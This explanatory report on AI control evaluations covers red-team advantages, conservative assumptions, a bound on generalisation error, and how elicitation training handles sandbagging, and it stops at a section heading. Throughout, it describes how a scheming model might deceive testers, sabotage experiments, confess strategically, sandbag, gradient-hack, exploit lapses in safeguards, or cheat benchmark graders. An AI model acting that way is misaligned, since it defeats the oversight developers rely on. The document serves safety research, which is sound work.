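# Conservative evaluation design and generalisation error in AI control

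## What a control evaluation measures, and what it leaves to generalisation

AI control is an approach to AI safety meant to keep outcomes acceptable even if an AI system intentionally tries to defeat the safety measures around it. In its main test, the control evaluation, a blue team builds the safety measures, a red team makes a model attack them, and the results give an estimate of how often a hostile model would succeed. A developer can use that estimate in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

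The safety case concerns real use but the estimate comes from a test, so the estimate is subject to generalisation error, the difference between what a test shows and what holds in real use. Designers of control evaluations try to cover this error by being conservative. They give the red team advantages that the model will lack, and they assume the worst about properties of the model that they cannot measure well. They may also keep a safety margin, a stated distance between the measured result and the level they judge unacceptable. Whether these precautions outweigh the error depends on how large they and the error are, and the test measures only some of these quantities.

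### Control and alignment

Control research is concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay from Redwood Research, the AI safety group that developed control evaluations, distinguishes two lines of defence. Alignment, in the essay's narrow sense, means making sure that models are not scheming, and control means making sure that they would be unable to get past the safety measures if they were. Scheming leads to catastrophe only if both defences fail. If there is a 10% chance that a model schemes, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall risk from scheming is 1%. A control evaluation concerns only the second probability, the chance of catastrophe if the model is scheming, and so do all the risk figures below.

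Companies already treat their own staff this way. In *AI Control*, a talk, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research says that Google tries to arrange its systems so that no single employee can read a customer's mail, rather than counting on never hiring a spy. Shlegeris expects control to be useless against sufficiently powerful systems and recommends it for the ones that come before them. *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* proposes that evaluations also cover the worst behaviour a model might show in use for any reason, such as tampered training data.

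Much of the appeal of control is that it does not require a developer to trust an account of how a model's motives will carry over to situations it has not yet met. A developer who wants to conclude that the model will stay harmless needs such an account, because tests cannot distinguish a scheming model from a harmless one. The scheming model behaves well under test because doing so serves its ends. It could also sabotage experiments on how motives carry over. Redwood Research imagines a researcher who trains a model to misbehave in some situations, then trains it to be honest on a limited range of questions, and checks whether it now admits the misbehaviour. A model that was already scheming might confess on purpose, so that the researcher comes to rely on honesty training.

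Control replaces this question about motives with one about ability. Shlegeris says in *AI Control* that threat modelling then "just becomes questions about model capabilities". He thinks these are much easier to answer because developers can train a model on a task and see how well it does, but have no comparable tool for finding out its motives.

### The steps of a control evaluation

The developer begins by deciding which of its models might be scheming. By default, Redwood Research would exclude only models that are too weak to plausibly be scheming. In *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Martin Soto admits that researchers do not yet have a clear threshold for this.

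The blue team then settles on the safety measures and writes them down. The measures may include people or other AI systems that monitor the model's output, limits on the information the model receives, and ordinary computer security. In Soto's account, these measures raise the level of ability that a model would need to cause the bad outcome.

Next, the red team studies the safeguards, looks for strategies that might defeat them, and prompts or further trains a model to carry one out. Ideally it starts from the model that the developer wants to deploy. Anything the red team may know, use or do is called an affordance, such as information about the safeguards, time, access to training, or repeated tries. According to Shlegeris's essay *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, his group at Redwood Research lets the red team study the kind of inputs that the test will contain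 and practise against the safeguards, but doesn't let it see the particular inputs used in the final test. The attacking model has to produce the attack on those inputs by itself.

To avoid causing a real catastrophe, testers run the attack on stand-in tasks with harmless substitutes for the bad outcome. Security inspectors at nuclear power plants face the same difficulty. Instead of attacking a running reactor, they usually have a red team carry out modified parts of an attack on as much of the real infrastructure as they safely can. *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* gives an example from SHADE-Arena, a collection of stand-in tasks for AI agents. The model has to sort receipts and settle debts among friends after a group holiday, and the attacking version also tries to secretly move money to an outside account. The testers can check whether the debts came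 out right and whether the money moved. The safeguards have no access to the check on the money, because nothing so reliable would exist in real use.

Finally, a judge turns the results into a risk estimate. A hostile model would pick whichever attack works best, so the judge uses the highest success rate among the red team's attacks. If the safeguards catch the model before it does harm, the blue team wins. Redwood Research justifies this rule by arguing that, in reality, developers who catch their model attacking are far more likely to shut it down until they have a credible solution.

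This procedure requires many rulings, which Soto would leave to an impartial "green team" that also consults outside experts. One ruling is on how far the red team may train the model. Soto would probably forbid the red team from adding a skill that the developer's tests, after allowing for deception, show the model lacks. Adding it would make the red team too strong, and the safeguards would be tested against a model that the developer is not going to deploy.

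### Tests by analogy and tests by a hostile stand-in

A developer could also test its safety measures without an attacker. *Protocol evaluations*, a post that compares the options, describes how to do this well. For example, a developer might have a plan for training and supervising a model to do alignment research, a field in which nobody can yet grade the answers reliably. To test the plan, the developer removes string theory from the model's training data and applies the same plan to string theory, using human supervisors who know about as little of that subject as the best alignment researchers know about alignment. It then grades the work against the physics it held back. This test by analogy runs on the actual model, and if the plan works in many such fields, it should also work in alignment research.

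The inference fails if the model is scheming and can tell that it is in such a test. String theory has no bearing on its prospects, so it can do excellent physics, let the developer adopt a poor plan, and sabotage the alignment research later. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* gives this worry some support by surveying findings that frontier models detect evaluations and behave differently as a result. A test by analogy therefore measures what happens if the model is not scheming, and gives little information about what happens if it is. It can also miss a very rare failure unless the testers include many opportunities for that failure to occur.

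In a control evaluation, a red team has the model attack, and the test measures how much harm results. The model doesn't choose whether to attack, so it matters much less whether it recognises the test. A commenter on *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* objected that models are good at noticing evaluations. The reply was that this makes no difference for control, because the testers tell the model to attack and measure whether it can. That is right about the model's motives, but it assumes that a model told to attack does its best. A scheming model might instead sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, and the red team relies on training to prevent that.

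A hostile stand-in can still reintroduce the problem of generalisation, depending on where its hostility comes from. In one design, the red team trains bad behaviour into a model, and the developer then applies its safety training and checks what survives. *Protocol evaluations* illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which the safety measure is to erase the model and retrain it from scratch by the original method. This removes everything the red team trained in, so the measure gets a perfect score. But if the original method produced a scheming model the first time, the developer now has another one. Bad behaviour that a red team installs may respond to training differently from bad behaviour that arose by itself.

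Control evaluations avoid this by never training the attacking model with the blue team's methods. If the safety plan includes training, the developer trains the real model and records how well it then fits the training data. The red team must supply a hostile model that fits the same data equally well, and the rest of the test uses that model. The test then estimates whether a model that performs this well in training could still cause a catastrophe, without relying on a theory of how training changes a model's motives.

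### Where the generalisation claims went

The objection to control evaluations is that they still rely on generalisation, but in a different place. A low attack success rate supports a claim about real use only if the red team attacks as well as a real schemer would, the test tasks are like real tasks, and the safeguards work in real use as they did in the test. Each condition is itself a claim about generalisation. *The limits of black-box evaluations* says more generally that tests that look only at a model's behaviour are useful but "require assumptions to support them".

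An early doubt about the red team appears in *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, a discussion thread. One participant could not see how to get good control evaluations without good evaluations of ability, and worried that defenders lose if there is "just one thing that we haven't looked for". The reply was that control does need good measurements of ability, but that the bar is lower than people think. Elicitation means using prompting or training to bring out a model's full ability so that testers can measure it. On this view, the red team only has to elicit the model's ability as well as the model itself could, and models may not be very good at that.

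To answer the claim that a single missed attack is fatal, the defender asked his critic to imagine N strategies that look equally good beforehand, of which the red team finds and tests all but one. If nothing sets the missing strategy apart, safeguards that withstand the others should usually withstand it too. This is a fair answer, but it weakens once the blue team has repaired its safeguards against each strategy the red team found, because the missing strategy is then the only one they haven't been repaired against. *The changing north star of AI control* raises a newer doubt about how much of the method presumes a human red team working without AI help, now that the line between human and AI red teams has started to blur.

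It is hard to match test tasks to real ones, even when everyone involved acts in good faith. Soto notes that even a test on a clone of the developer's own systems needs made-up inputs, which will probably differ from the real ones. *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* points out that if the bad outcome needs some kind of access that the honest tasks rarely need, such as an internet connection, the blue team can do very well by flagging every use of it. That safeguard would be much less useful in a real deployment where honest work uses the internet all day. The post's writers, at Redwood Research, also did not expect to be able to take realistic tasks from the deployments of the time, because agents then had little autonomy and little access to dangerous resources.

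Safeguards can also weaken between the test and real use. Soto's example is an employee who skips part of the procedure out of laziness or malice. He expects a misaligned system to notice this quickly and exploit it, so he wants evaluators to ask whether the other safeguards still work when one fails.

Defenders answer that the test is deliberately harsher than reality. In Redwood Research's essay on conservative assumptions, Shlegeris says he usually assumes, among other things, that the attacker is always trying to subvert the safeguards, knows exactly what they are, and can have all its copies follow one coordinated strategy. He considers each assumption plausible and adds that a technique that works under them would also be enough if they turned out false. Redwood Research similarly argues that the red team has more time to think than the model does, knows more about the countermeasures,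 and can fail and try again.

Shlegeris writes that "you can't completely escape from methodological messiness", and his first example is the decision about which models to trust. He also points out that planning has to be non-conservative somewhere, or no plan would pass. In his own work, that place is the model's skill at producing a successful attack. The red team measures this skill instead of assuming it is unlimited, so the test's central quantity is the one that no pessimistic assumption protects.

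The reply answers some of the objections better than others. Giving the red team extra time and information directly addresses the concern that it may not be as capable as a schemer, but it doesn't make the tasks more realistic or keep an employee from skipping a step. At best, it raises the red team's measured success rate enough to compensate for those faults, and the design of the test doesn't guarantee that the increase will be large enough.

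### Adding up the error

The following accounting is this report's own, not a published result. It uses five quantities, all in percentage points of the probability that the bad outcome occurs over a given period of use if the model attacks.

- m is the measured attack success rate, for the best attack that the red team found.
- e is the sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from running only a limited number of test episodes.
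- g is the search gap, how much better the red team's best possible attack is than the one it found.
- t is the transfer gap, how much more often an attack succeeds in real use than in the test, taken for the worst attack the model could choose.
- a is the slack, how far the red team's best possible attack exceeds the deployed model's best possible attack. It is negative if the model can do what the red team cannot and has a better attack as a result.

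The claim is that

true risk ≤ m + e + g + t − a

The derivation starts with success rates under the test conditions. The attack that the red team found has a true success rate of at most m + e. The best attack that the red team could have built does better by g, so its rate is at most m + e + g. The deployed model's best attack falls short of that by a, so its rate is at most m + e + g − a, and no other attack open to the model does better in the test. By the definition of t, moving from the test to real use raises the success rate of any attack open to the model by at most t, so none can have a success rate above m + e + g + t − a in real use. Since e normally comes with a confidence level, such as 95%, the whole bound holds only at that level.

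Suppose the measured rate is 2%, the sampling error 1%, the search gap 3% and the transfer gap 2%. The bound then depends on the slack, which doesn't change the reported 2%. With a slack of 5%, the bound is 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 − 5 = 3%. With no slack, it is 8%. If the slack is −4%, because the model has a better attack than any the red team could have built, the bound is 12%.

Conservative design covers the error when the slack a is at least e + g + t, because the true risk cannot then exceed the measured rate. The example requires a slack of 6 points, so even the favourable case falls one point short. A safety margin does not change the bound. Instead, the developer demands a lower m, and the margin must cover whatever part of e + g + t the slack does not. The developer can also reduce t directly by stating a design basis, which is the range of conditions under which it has shown the system to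 be safe, and keeping real use within that range.

Of the five quantities, the evaluation measures m, and ordinary statistics give e. The other three depend on things outside the test: attacks the red team did not find, conditions the test did not include, and whether the model held back. The objections about the red team concern g and a, and those about tasks and safeguards concern t.

Redwood Research guesses that if control evaluations directly put the chance of catastrophe below 1%, given scheming, the actual risk is "probably more like 5% to 20%", because the evaluation itself may have failed. In the terms above, e + g + t − a would have to be at least 4 percentage points at the low end of that range and 19 at the high end. So although Redwood designed the test to favour the red team, it did not expect the slack to absorb the error. *Protocol evaluations* similarly holds that even extremely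 good results would leave too much uncertainty to keep the risk from powerful systems under 1%.

Neither work derives its figure, and the range from 5% to 20% could describe different situations. Every evaluation might understate the risk by about ten percentage points. Alternatively, nine evaluations in ten might be accurate and the tenth worthless, with a model that nearly always succeeds. The average risk is about the same in both cases, but an extra margin of ten points would correct the evaluations in the first case and barely reduce the error of the worthless one in the second.

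### Measured, directional and asserted conservatism

People call an evaluation conservative for very different reasons, and what a reader may subtract in place of a depends on the reason. Conservatism is measured when someone has estimated the slack. Suppose a red team with full documentation of the safeguards succeeds in 9% of its attempts, while an equally skilled team, given only the information the deployed model will have, succeeds in 4%. If the red team differs from the model only in the information it has, the slack is about 5 percentage points. This estimate has its own errors, since both rates come from limited runs and either team may have missed its best attack, but it is specific enough for a critic to dispute.

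With directional conservatism, we can argue that the slack is not negative, but we don't have an argument for its size. Suppose the red team has three weeks to plan and the model will have a few seconds. If the red team also has everything else the model has, its best possible attack is at least as good as the model's, because it can ignore the extra time. The slack is therefore at least zero, but it might be a tenth of a point or ten points. Until someone finds out how large it is, the only safe value to subtract is zero, which gives 8% in the worked example. Shlegeris's remark that a technique good enough for the pessimistic case is good enough for the milder one is a directional argument.

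Conservatism is merely asserted when nobody has shown even the sign of the slack. A developer might call its evaluation conservative because experienced security engineers made up the red team. Their experience doesn't show whether the model knows a method that would not occur to them. If the model does, the slack may be negative, so subtracting zero for it is no longer safe. The evaluation then sets no upper limit on the risk until someone bounds how far the model's best attack could exceed the red team's.

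## Giving the red team advantages the model lacks

A control evaluation is called conservative partly because the red team can do things the deployed model probably cannot, such as read about the safeguards, plan for weeks and try again after a failure. *Near and medium term AI control safety cases*, an outline of how developers might use these tests, describes the result as a "worst-case bound" on what the models could do. The test can give such a bound only if the slack, a, is at least zero, which defenders argue it is.

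### The superset argument

An attack here means a complete way of behaving, covering every input the model might receive. Let M be the set of attacks that the deployed model could carry out, and R the set that the red team could build for the test. Assume that everything in M is also in R. Then whichever attack in M succeeds most often is in R as well, so the best attack in R succeeds at least as often. If p(x) is the success rate of attack x under the test conditions,

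if M ⊆ R, then max p(x) over R ≥ max p(x) over M

The slack is the left side minus the right side, so it is at least zero.

The argument is valid, and defenders can use it without knowing what is in either set. It also explains why they give the red team advantages so freely. The red team can ignore any advantage, so each one can add attacks to R but can't remove any. The same reasoning appears in work on human misuse, where *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives its red team every resource that a novice misuser would have.

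A red team may be unable to ignore an advantage when the attacker is a language model and the advantage is extra text in its prompt. A participant in *On requiring very good capability evaluations* pointed out that a model can infer things about a person from one input that it would not infer from a longer one. A human can set a document aside, but a model reads the whole prompt and may reason differently because of the extra text, so it might never produce an attack that it would have produced from the shorter prompt. An easy remedy is to run the test both with and without the extra text and count the higher success rate.

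The assumption that M lies inside R is harder to satisfy. Extra time and documents do not let a red team find an attack that only the model could devise. If such an attack exists and works better than anything in R, the slack is negative, no matter how many advantages the red team has. A defender in the same discussion thought this unlikely for the first AI systems able to transform the economy, but still saw a 10% to 20% chance that they would have some ability that humans would not think of and safeguards would not cover.

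### Whether the model lacks the advantage

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) lists four advantages that a red team may currently have over the model. The red team can revise an attack that fails, use knowledge such as the company's security protocols, use aids such as a search engine, and get help from less capable but trusted AI systems. Whether these are really advantages depends as much on what the model can do in deployment as on what the red team can do.

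The model usually can't revise a failed attack because the safeguards will probably catch it the first time. Balesni and colleagues note an exception for safeguards that replace a suspicious output with the work of a weaker, trusted model without anyone investigating. A scheming model could then fail many times unnoticed, an advantage that the test was supposed to reserve for the red team. Even if the model learned nothing from its failures, a hundred independent tries with a 1% chance of success each would give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

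The model may also know more about the safeguards than the developer expects. In Redwood Research's essay on conservative assumptions, Shlegeris lists several ways it could learn about them. Its training data may contain news reports and published papers about the company's safety measures, and the company may train it on details of its own software to make it better at its job. The model can also notice some safeguards from their effects, for instance when another model's action replaces its own. A search engine also gives the red team no advantage over the model if the deployed agent browses the web for its work.

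Help from trusted AI systems has a more limited purpose. Balesni and colleagues suggest using it to narrow the gap between human red-teamers and a superhuman model. Narrowing that gap doesn't show that the red team has become more capable than the model.

Extra time to plan seems the safest advantage to give a red team, since it can take months and the model may have to answer at once, but the advantage shrinks if a developer runs many fast copies of the model. If the copies together do research 30 times as fast as the human staff, they do five years of the staff's thinking in two months. A red team about as large as the staff that has planned for two months is then ahead only if the copies spend less than a thirtieth of their thinking on attacks. A defender can argue that they will, because training discourages wasted effort and monitors would probably notice that much planning, but then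 the red team's head start depends on the monitors that the evaluation is meant to test. The head start also shrinks whenever the developer changes its software or safeguards, because the red team spent those months studying the earlier version.

### Help with planning and help with execution

The red team's advantages need a limit. If its members could see the test inputs, they could write a polished attack for each one by hand, and the test would measure their skill instead of the model's. Shlegeris's limit is that the red team can plan an attack, but the model has to carry it out.

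The red team produces an attack policy, a procedure for turning any input into an attack. While making this policy, the red team can study and practise, and Redwood Research also lets it calculate how often the model should attack. Once the test begins, the model has to act on unseen inputs without that help.

In Redwood's original control experiments, the attack policy wrote code with deliberate hidden flaws, and some of that code got past every safeguard. Shlegeris and his colleagues measured how often the policy produced such code, rather than concluding from its existence that the safeguards were worthless. The success rate therefore reflects how well the model carries out a plan that is about as good as people can devise.

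Keeping the inputs secret also helps to distinguish skill from memorisation. Shlegeris warns that training a model for a test can teach it a new skill when the aim is to measure one it already has. To guard against this, he wants a large variety of tasks and a clear separation between training and test examples, so that the model can't succeed by memorising a few patterns.

Evaluations sometimes give the red team unrealistically large advantages in planning. For one study, Shlegeris's collaborators computed the best attack rate with a numerical method that needed graphics processors. He calls it "basically absurd" to think that a model could do this in its head, but he knows of no choice as principled as assuming that it picks the best available strategy. He has a similar worry about red teams that search for inputs that reliably fool a monitor and then teach them to the attacking model,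 because the resulting policy might be much more capable than anything the model could manage in real use.

The slack from planning help depends on how hard planning is. Shlegeris argues that for the safeguards he expects developers to use, an able person who knows mathematics and game theory can often find a nearly optimal strategy in less than an hour. If the model can do the same thinking unaided, the red team's plan is hardly better than the model's own, so the slack is small. If the model can't, the slack may be large, and some safeguards that would have worked will fail the test. The slack isn't negative in either case, but a developer who doesn't know which case holds can't tell how much slack to subtract.

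There is no such safety margin for execution. The attacking model is normally the one the developer plans to deploy, so at best it carries out attacks as well as a scheming version would. If it holds back in the test, the deployed model will execute attacks better than the red team's model did.

### The attack the red team finds

The superset argument does not limit the search gap, g, between the best attack the red team could have built and the one it found. An unskilled or hurried red team can leave a large gap even with every advantage on the list.

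*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) reports that the method used to produce an attack policy can greatly affect a monitor's measured miss rate, which is the share of attacks the monitor fails to flag. This is a practical problem because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all used evaluations that measure miss rates in recent system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing. A low miss rate in a system card may therefore reflect either a good monitor or a poor method of producing attacks.

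Balesni and colleagues therefore require the red team to be more capable than the AI system at subverting the safeguards. Otherwise, the red team's failure is not strong evidence that the system would fail too. They know of no reliable way to demonstrate that a red team meets this condition, and they are unsure whether any could for sufficiently capable systems. They think a red team may meet it at present because of the four advantages.

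The red team's best possible attack is better than the model's best attack by a (the slack), and better than the attack the red team found by g (the search gap). The attack it found is therefore better than the model's best by a − g, so a must be at least g for the red team to match the model in practice. The superset argument shows only that a is at least zero. For example, if the slack were 2 percentage points and the search gap 6, the model's best attack would succeed 4 points more often than the one in the test, even though the red team could have built everything the model could.

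Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested how well models could get other models to break their own rules, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The attacks imitated human red-teamers and did not target a full set of control measures. But if control measures behave the same way, a red team weaker than the monitor might almost never get past it, even if a stronger model often would.

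There is also evidence that better information can make up for lower ability. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied the programs that automatically grade AI agents on benchmark tasks. Agents can sometimes cheat by passing these checks without doing the task. The researchers had one copy of Gemini 3 Flash look for ways to cheat and another repair the grader after each successful cheat. They let the cheating copy read the grader's code, which an agent would not normally see, and shared repairs between tasks.

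They then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the repaired graders without seeing the code. On KernelBench, which tests writing fast programs for graphics processors, its success rate was 76% against the original graders and 0% against the repaired ones. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the rate fell from 39% to 17%. A weaker attacker with more information had helped produce defences that held up, at least partly, against a stronger attacker with less. This is encouraging but indirect support for the condition that Balesni and colleagues set, because the experiment measured how well the repairs worked and did not compare the quality of the two attackers' attacks.

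The defender in *On requiring very good capability evaluations* gives a different reason not to panic about a missed attack. If safeguards would stop and catch the model on all but one of N equally promising strategies, and the model can't tell which one they miss, it has only a 1 in N chance of picking that one.

Suppose N = 10 and the red team tested only the nine strategies that fail. It reports a success rate of 0%. The strategy it missed would have succeeded every time, so the search gap is 100 points. The model has to guess and succeeds 10% of the time, so the slack is 90 points. Leaving out sampling error and the transfer gap, the bound is 0 + 100 − 90 = 10%. The slack keeps the risk far below 100%, but the reported 0% is still too low. The slack would also shrink if the model could do better than guess. A model that expects the developer to have dealt with everything a human red team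 would think of could look for the strategy that humans would think of last, and its odds might then be much better than one in ten.

The mathematics also supports the defender's view that the red team doesn't have to find every strategy. The slack is non-negative whenever the best attack in R succeeds at least as often as the best attack in M, even if the two attacks have nothing in common. An attack that only the model could devise therefore undermines the argument only if it succeeds more often than any attack the red team could have built.

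A developer can make a weak search easier to notice by checking whether the red team succeeds in at least one setting. In *ACEA* (2026), which matches automated attackers against defended models, the same attacker facing the same weak defence succeeded 0% of the time with one target model and 70% with another. From the first figure alone, a developer could have concluded that the attacker was useless or the defence excellent, but the difference came from the target model. A developer can also plot the red team's best result against the effort spent. If the curve is still rising when the work stops, the search gap is probably not small.

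The red team's motivation also matters. Balesni and colleagues point out that finding a serious flaw may delay a deployment that the red team's employer wants. They suggest basing part of red-teamers' pay on the flaws they find, not giving them stock options in the developer, and including outsiders such as government safety institutes.

### Repairs that fit only known attacks

Balesni and colleagues propose a process in which the blue team changes its safeguards after a successful attack, and then a new round begins. This continues until the red team has no further proposals that the judge accepts. The process should improve the safeguards, but it makes the last round a poor measure of them, since by then the blue team has seen and answered everything this red team could think of. The safeguards can therefore pass the last round even if they would fail against other attacks, a problem statisticians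 call overfitting.

Suppose, for example, that there are 20 equally promising routes past the safeguards, and half of them work. The red team finds 12 routes, of which 6 work, so its first result of 50% is also accurate for the routes it hasn't found. The blue team then blocks those 6 routes individually, and the red team tries its 12 again and scores 0%. Of the 8 routes that nobody tested, 4 still work. A model that picks a route at random now succeeds 20% of the time, down from 50%, and a model that can guess which routes the red team would have found, and avoids them, still succeeds 50% of the time. The repairs therefore reduced the measured rate by more than they reduced the risk from either model.

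Zhong and colleagues tested for this with attacks from outside their loop. They told the stronger model to carry out ways of cheating that other teams had published, including some that humans had discovered. On KernelBench, the repairs cut the success rate of these attacks from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, they cut it by only about a fifth, from 50% to 39%, whereas they had cut the success rate of attacks the stronger model devised itself by more than half, from 39% to 17%. Part of that difference may come from the instructions, since a model that is told how to cheat is a stronger attacker than one that has to devise its own method. Still, anyone who looked only at the model's own attacks would have overestimated the repairs.

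The better result on KernelBench is consistent with the defenders' claim that generic safeguards generalise. All the tasks in that study share one grader, so a repair the model made for one task could protect the others. In the task the researchers examined most closely, the final grader contained code from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal Bench tasks have more test code of their own, so a shared repair covers less. A blue team that wants its results to generalise should prefer repairs that remove a whole type of weakness, and should be able to explain why a repair does more than block the attack that prompted it.

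Automated attackers may make overfitting worse, because the attacks they try are not a balanced sample. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured how often an attacking model that learned from its earlier results produced a new attack that resembled a previous success more closely than a previous failure. In one part of the experiment, this happened for 13.4% of attacks, against 9.3% if successes and failures had been equally likely to be the closest match. Attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded about 13 or 14 percentage points more often than the rest, so the attacker had reason to favour them. But an attacker that keeps returning to what worked before will explore fewer new approaches, and a blue team that makes repairs based on its attacks will see a narrower range of them.

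The same experiment is somewhat reassuring about overfitting. If each update to the defending model had merely blocked the latest successful attacks, attacks resembling them should have lost most of their edge after the update. In the part of the experiment where attacker and defender trained together, however, their edge was only slightly smaller just after an update (11.2 points) than at other times (12.0 points). Crude overfitting like that in the 20-route example would probably have produced a larger drop, although an update too small to change much would also leave the edge nearly the same.

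Developers can guard against overfitting by withholding some attacks from the blue team until the final test. A second red team that took no part in the earlier rounds is even better, because it may try routes that the first team would not have. The blue team must not then fix its safeguards against the second team's attacks and report the new score, because those attacks would no longer be an independent test. Balesni and colleagues also suggest limiting how much the blue team learns about the details of successful attacks, and paying it more if it wins in fewer rounds, to reward safeguards that are sound from the start.

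Comparing the findings of two red teams can also give a rough estimate of how many routes both have missed. If the first finds 12 routes and the second finds 10, with 6 in common, the method biologists use to count fish in a lake gives a total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 distinct routes between them, so about 4 remain. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every route is equally easy to find. Red-teamers with similar training tend to find the same routes, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out routes that no human would think of.

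More teams also reduce the influence of luck. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacking and a defending model trained against each other in three runs of the same length. The attackers succeeded in 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2% of their attempts over all of training. A developer that had done only the second run would have seen about half the success rate of the first.

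### Measuring slack by removing an advantage

A developer can estimate the slack by running the test twice, once with all the red team's advantages and once with one removed. If nothing else changes, the fall in the red team's success rate is an estimate of how much that advantage contributed. This difference counts as slack only if the developer has evidence that the deployed model lacks the advantage.

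To extend the earlier documentation example, suppose a red team with full documentation of the safeguards succeeds in 48 of 400 episodes (12%), and an equally skilled team without it succeeds in 28 of 400 (7%). The developer needs a separate team because people who have read the documents can't forget them. The difference is 5 points, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 9, so a cautious developer would subtract only 1 point. With 1,600 episodes per team and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 3 points to 7.

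The developer then has to find out whether the model knows what is in the documents. It could train a copy of the model to answer questions about half of the facts in them and see whether the copy can answer questions about the other half. Suppose the copy gets most of them right, and the developer runs the test a third time, giving the red team only the facts that the model could supply. If the team succeeds in 11% of episodes, only 1 of the 5 points counts as slack, which is less than the sampling error. This method probably errs on the safe side by overestimating what the model knows, since the training may teach the copy things that the model would not have worked out alone.

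The success rate can also fall because the attacker searches less effectively. Zhong and colleagues describe a way of cheating on a KernelBench task that models used twice when they could see the grader's code. In 49 attempts without the code, no model thought of it, though the researchers say that a model could in principle have done so. Seeing the code therefore helped the attacker find an attack that was already available to it. The advantage reduced the search gap without creating slack, but a removal test would still have recorded a difference.

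In symbols, let m₁ and g₁ be the measured success rate and search gap with the advantage, and m₀ and g₀ the same quantities without it. The best possible attacks then succeed at rates of m₁ + g₁ and m₀ + g₀. If removing the advantage leaves the red team with exactly the model's options, the slack is

a = (m₁ − m₀) + (g₁ − g₀)

The removal test gives only the first bracket. If the team without the advantage is also worse at searching, g₀ is larger than g₁ and the test overstates the slack.

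The equation also shows that a developer can't count the same slack twice. Substituting it into the bound m₁ + e + g₁ + t − a gives m₀ + e + g₀ + t, apart from the sampling error in the second test. In the example, if the model does lack the documents, the developer may report 12% and let the 5 points cover some of the other errors. If it reports 7% instead, those 5 points no longer cover any other error, so it can't also call the test conservative because the red team had documentation.

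Adding up the falls in success rate from removing each advantage separately can also mislead. Suppose that in the same example the red team succeeds 8% of the time with the documents but no practice runs, and 6% of the time with neither. The separate falls of 5 and 4 points add up to 9, but removing both advantages lowers the rate by only 6 points, because the documents were most useful to a team that could practise using them. If either advantage can stand in for the other, removing both can instead lower the rate by more than the sum of the separate falls. A developer should therefore remove together all the advantages that the model is known to lack.

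Published tests show that the value of a red-team advantage depends heavily on the setting. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that work with online business software, compared an attacker with one try, an attacker that repeated the same attack up to three times, and an attacker that could change its attack over three tries. This design suits a removal test because it separates the value of extra tries from the value of learning between them. When the test environment contained cues that made fixed attacks more effective, the gain from adapting shrank to about 4 points. The paper treats the version without those cues as the fairer test. A developer would have little reason to expect the same 4-point gain in a different deployment.

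A lot of practice may help far more than that. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, each attacking model made 36,864 attacks during training. The median success rate rose from 4.2% over the first three training updates to 40.1% over the last three, even though the defending model was learning too. Because the defender changed during training, this is not a clean removal test, but it suggests that a model which has to succeed on its first attempt could be a much weaker attacker than a red team with thousands of practice runs. A developer could measure this more cleanly by having someone outside the red team train the model to follow attack instructions in general, and then letting the red team choose only the instruction.

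Removal tests also need enough episodes to be informative. In *ACEA*, three runs of the same pairing against the same target gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. A developer who got 20% with an advantage and 0% without it might claim 20 points of slack, even though chance alone can produce that difference.

Time to plan is the hardest advantage to remove, because nobody can make experts plan as a model would in the moment before it answers. The developer could instead ask the model to devise its own strategy, and Shlegeris's group has tested how well models do this. But a scheming model has a reason to offer a poor plan and withhold a better one. Training the model to produce good plans is also hard, because there are few examples to train on. A low score for either reason would make the experts' extra planning time look more important than it is.

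## Whether training brings out a model's full ability

The slack in carrying out an attack depends on whether the attacking model does its best, and a scheming model has a reason to hold back. The red team tries to overcome this by training the model to attack, so the quality of the test depends on how well that training brings out the model's full ability.

### The sample-efficiency assumption

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised training, a developer collects demonstrations, which are inputs paired with good outputs, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions of those outputs get worse. Gradient descent works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers it:

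θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. After enough steps, the model tends to produce outputs like the demonstrated ones.

Control evaluations don't rely on any theory of how training changes a model's motives, but their developers do assume that gradient descent is reasonably sample-efficient. That is, training on labelled examples forces a model to fit them about as well as it can, without needing an enormous number of them. With present technology, the developers would not base a safety argument on any other property of a model's internals or of how its training generalises. They accept that inspecting a model's internals can reveal evidence of danger, but they don't treat finding none as strong evidence of safety.

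The argument for the assumption is that in supervised training the developer, rather than the model, chooses the inputs and the right answers. To hold back, the model would have to keep predicting those answers less well than it could, while every step of gradient descent pushed it to predict them better. A model that did this by deliberately steering how training changes its parameters would be gradient hacking. The assumption requires that models can't do this, though its defenders suggest that developers may be able to test for the ability instead of assuming that models lack it.

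The assumption is weaker than it may seem, because "reasonably" sets no numerical threshold and so guarantees little in a field with only a handful of examples. The assumption also concerns only how well the model fits the examples, and a model that perfectly fits a mediocre attacker's demonstrations will attack only as well as that attacker.

### What demonstrations recover

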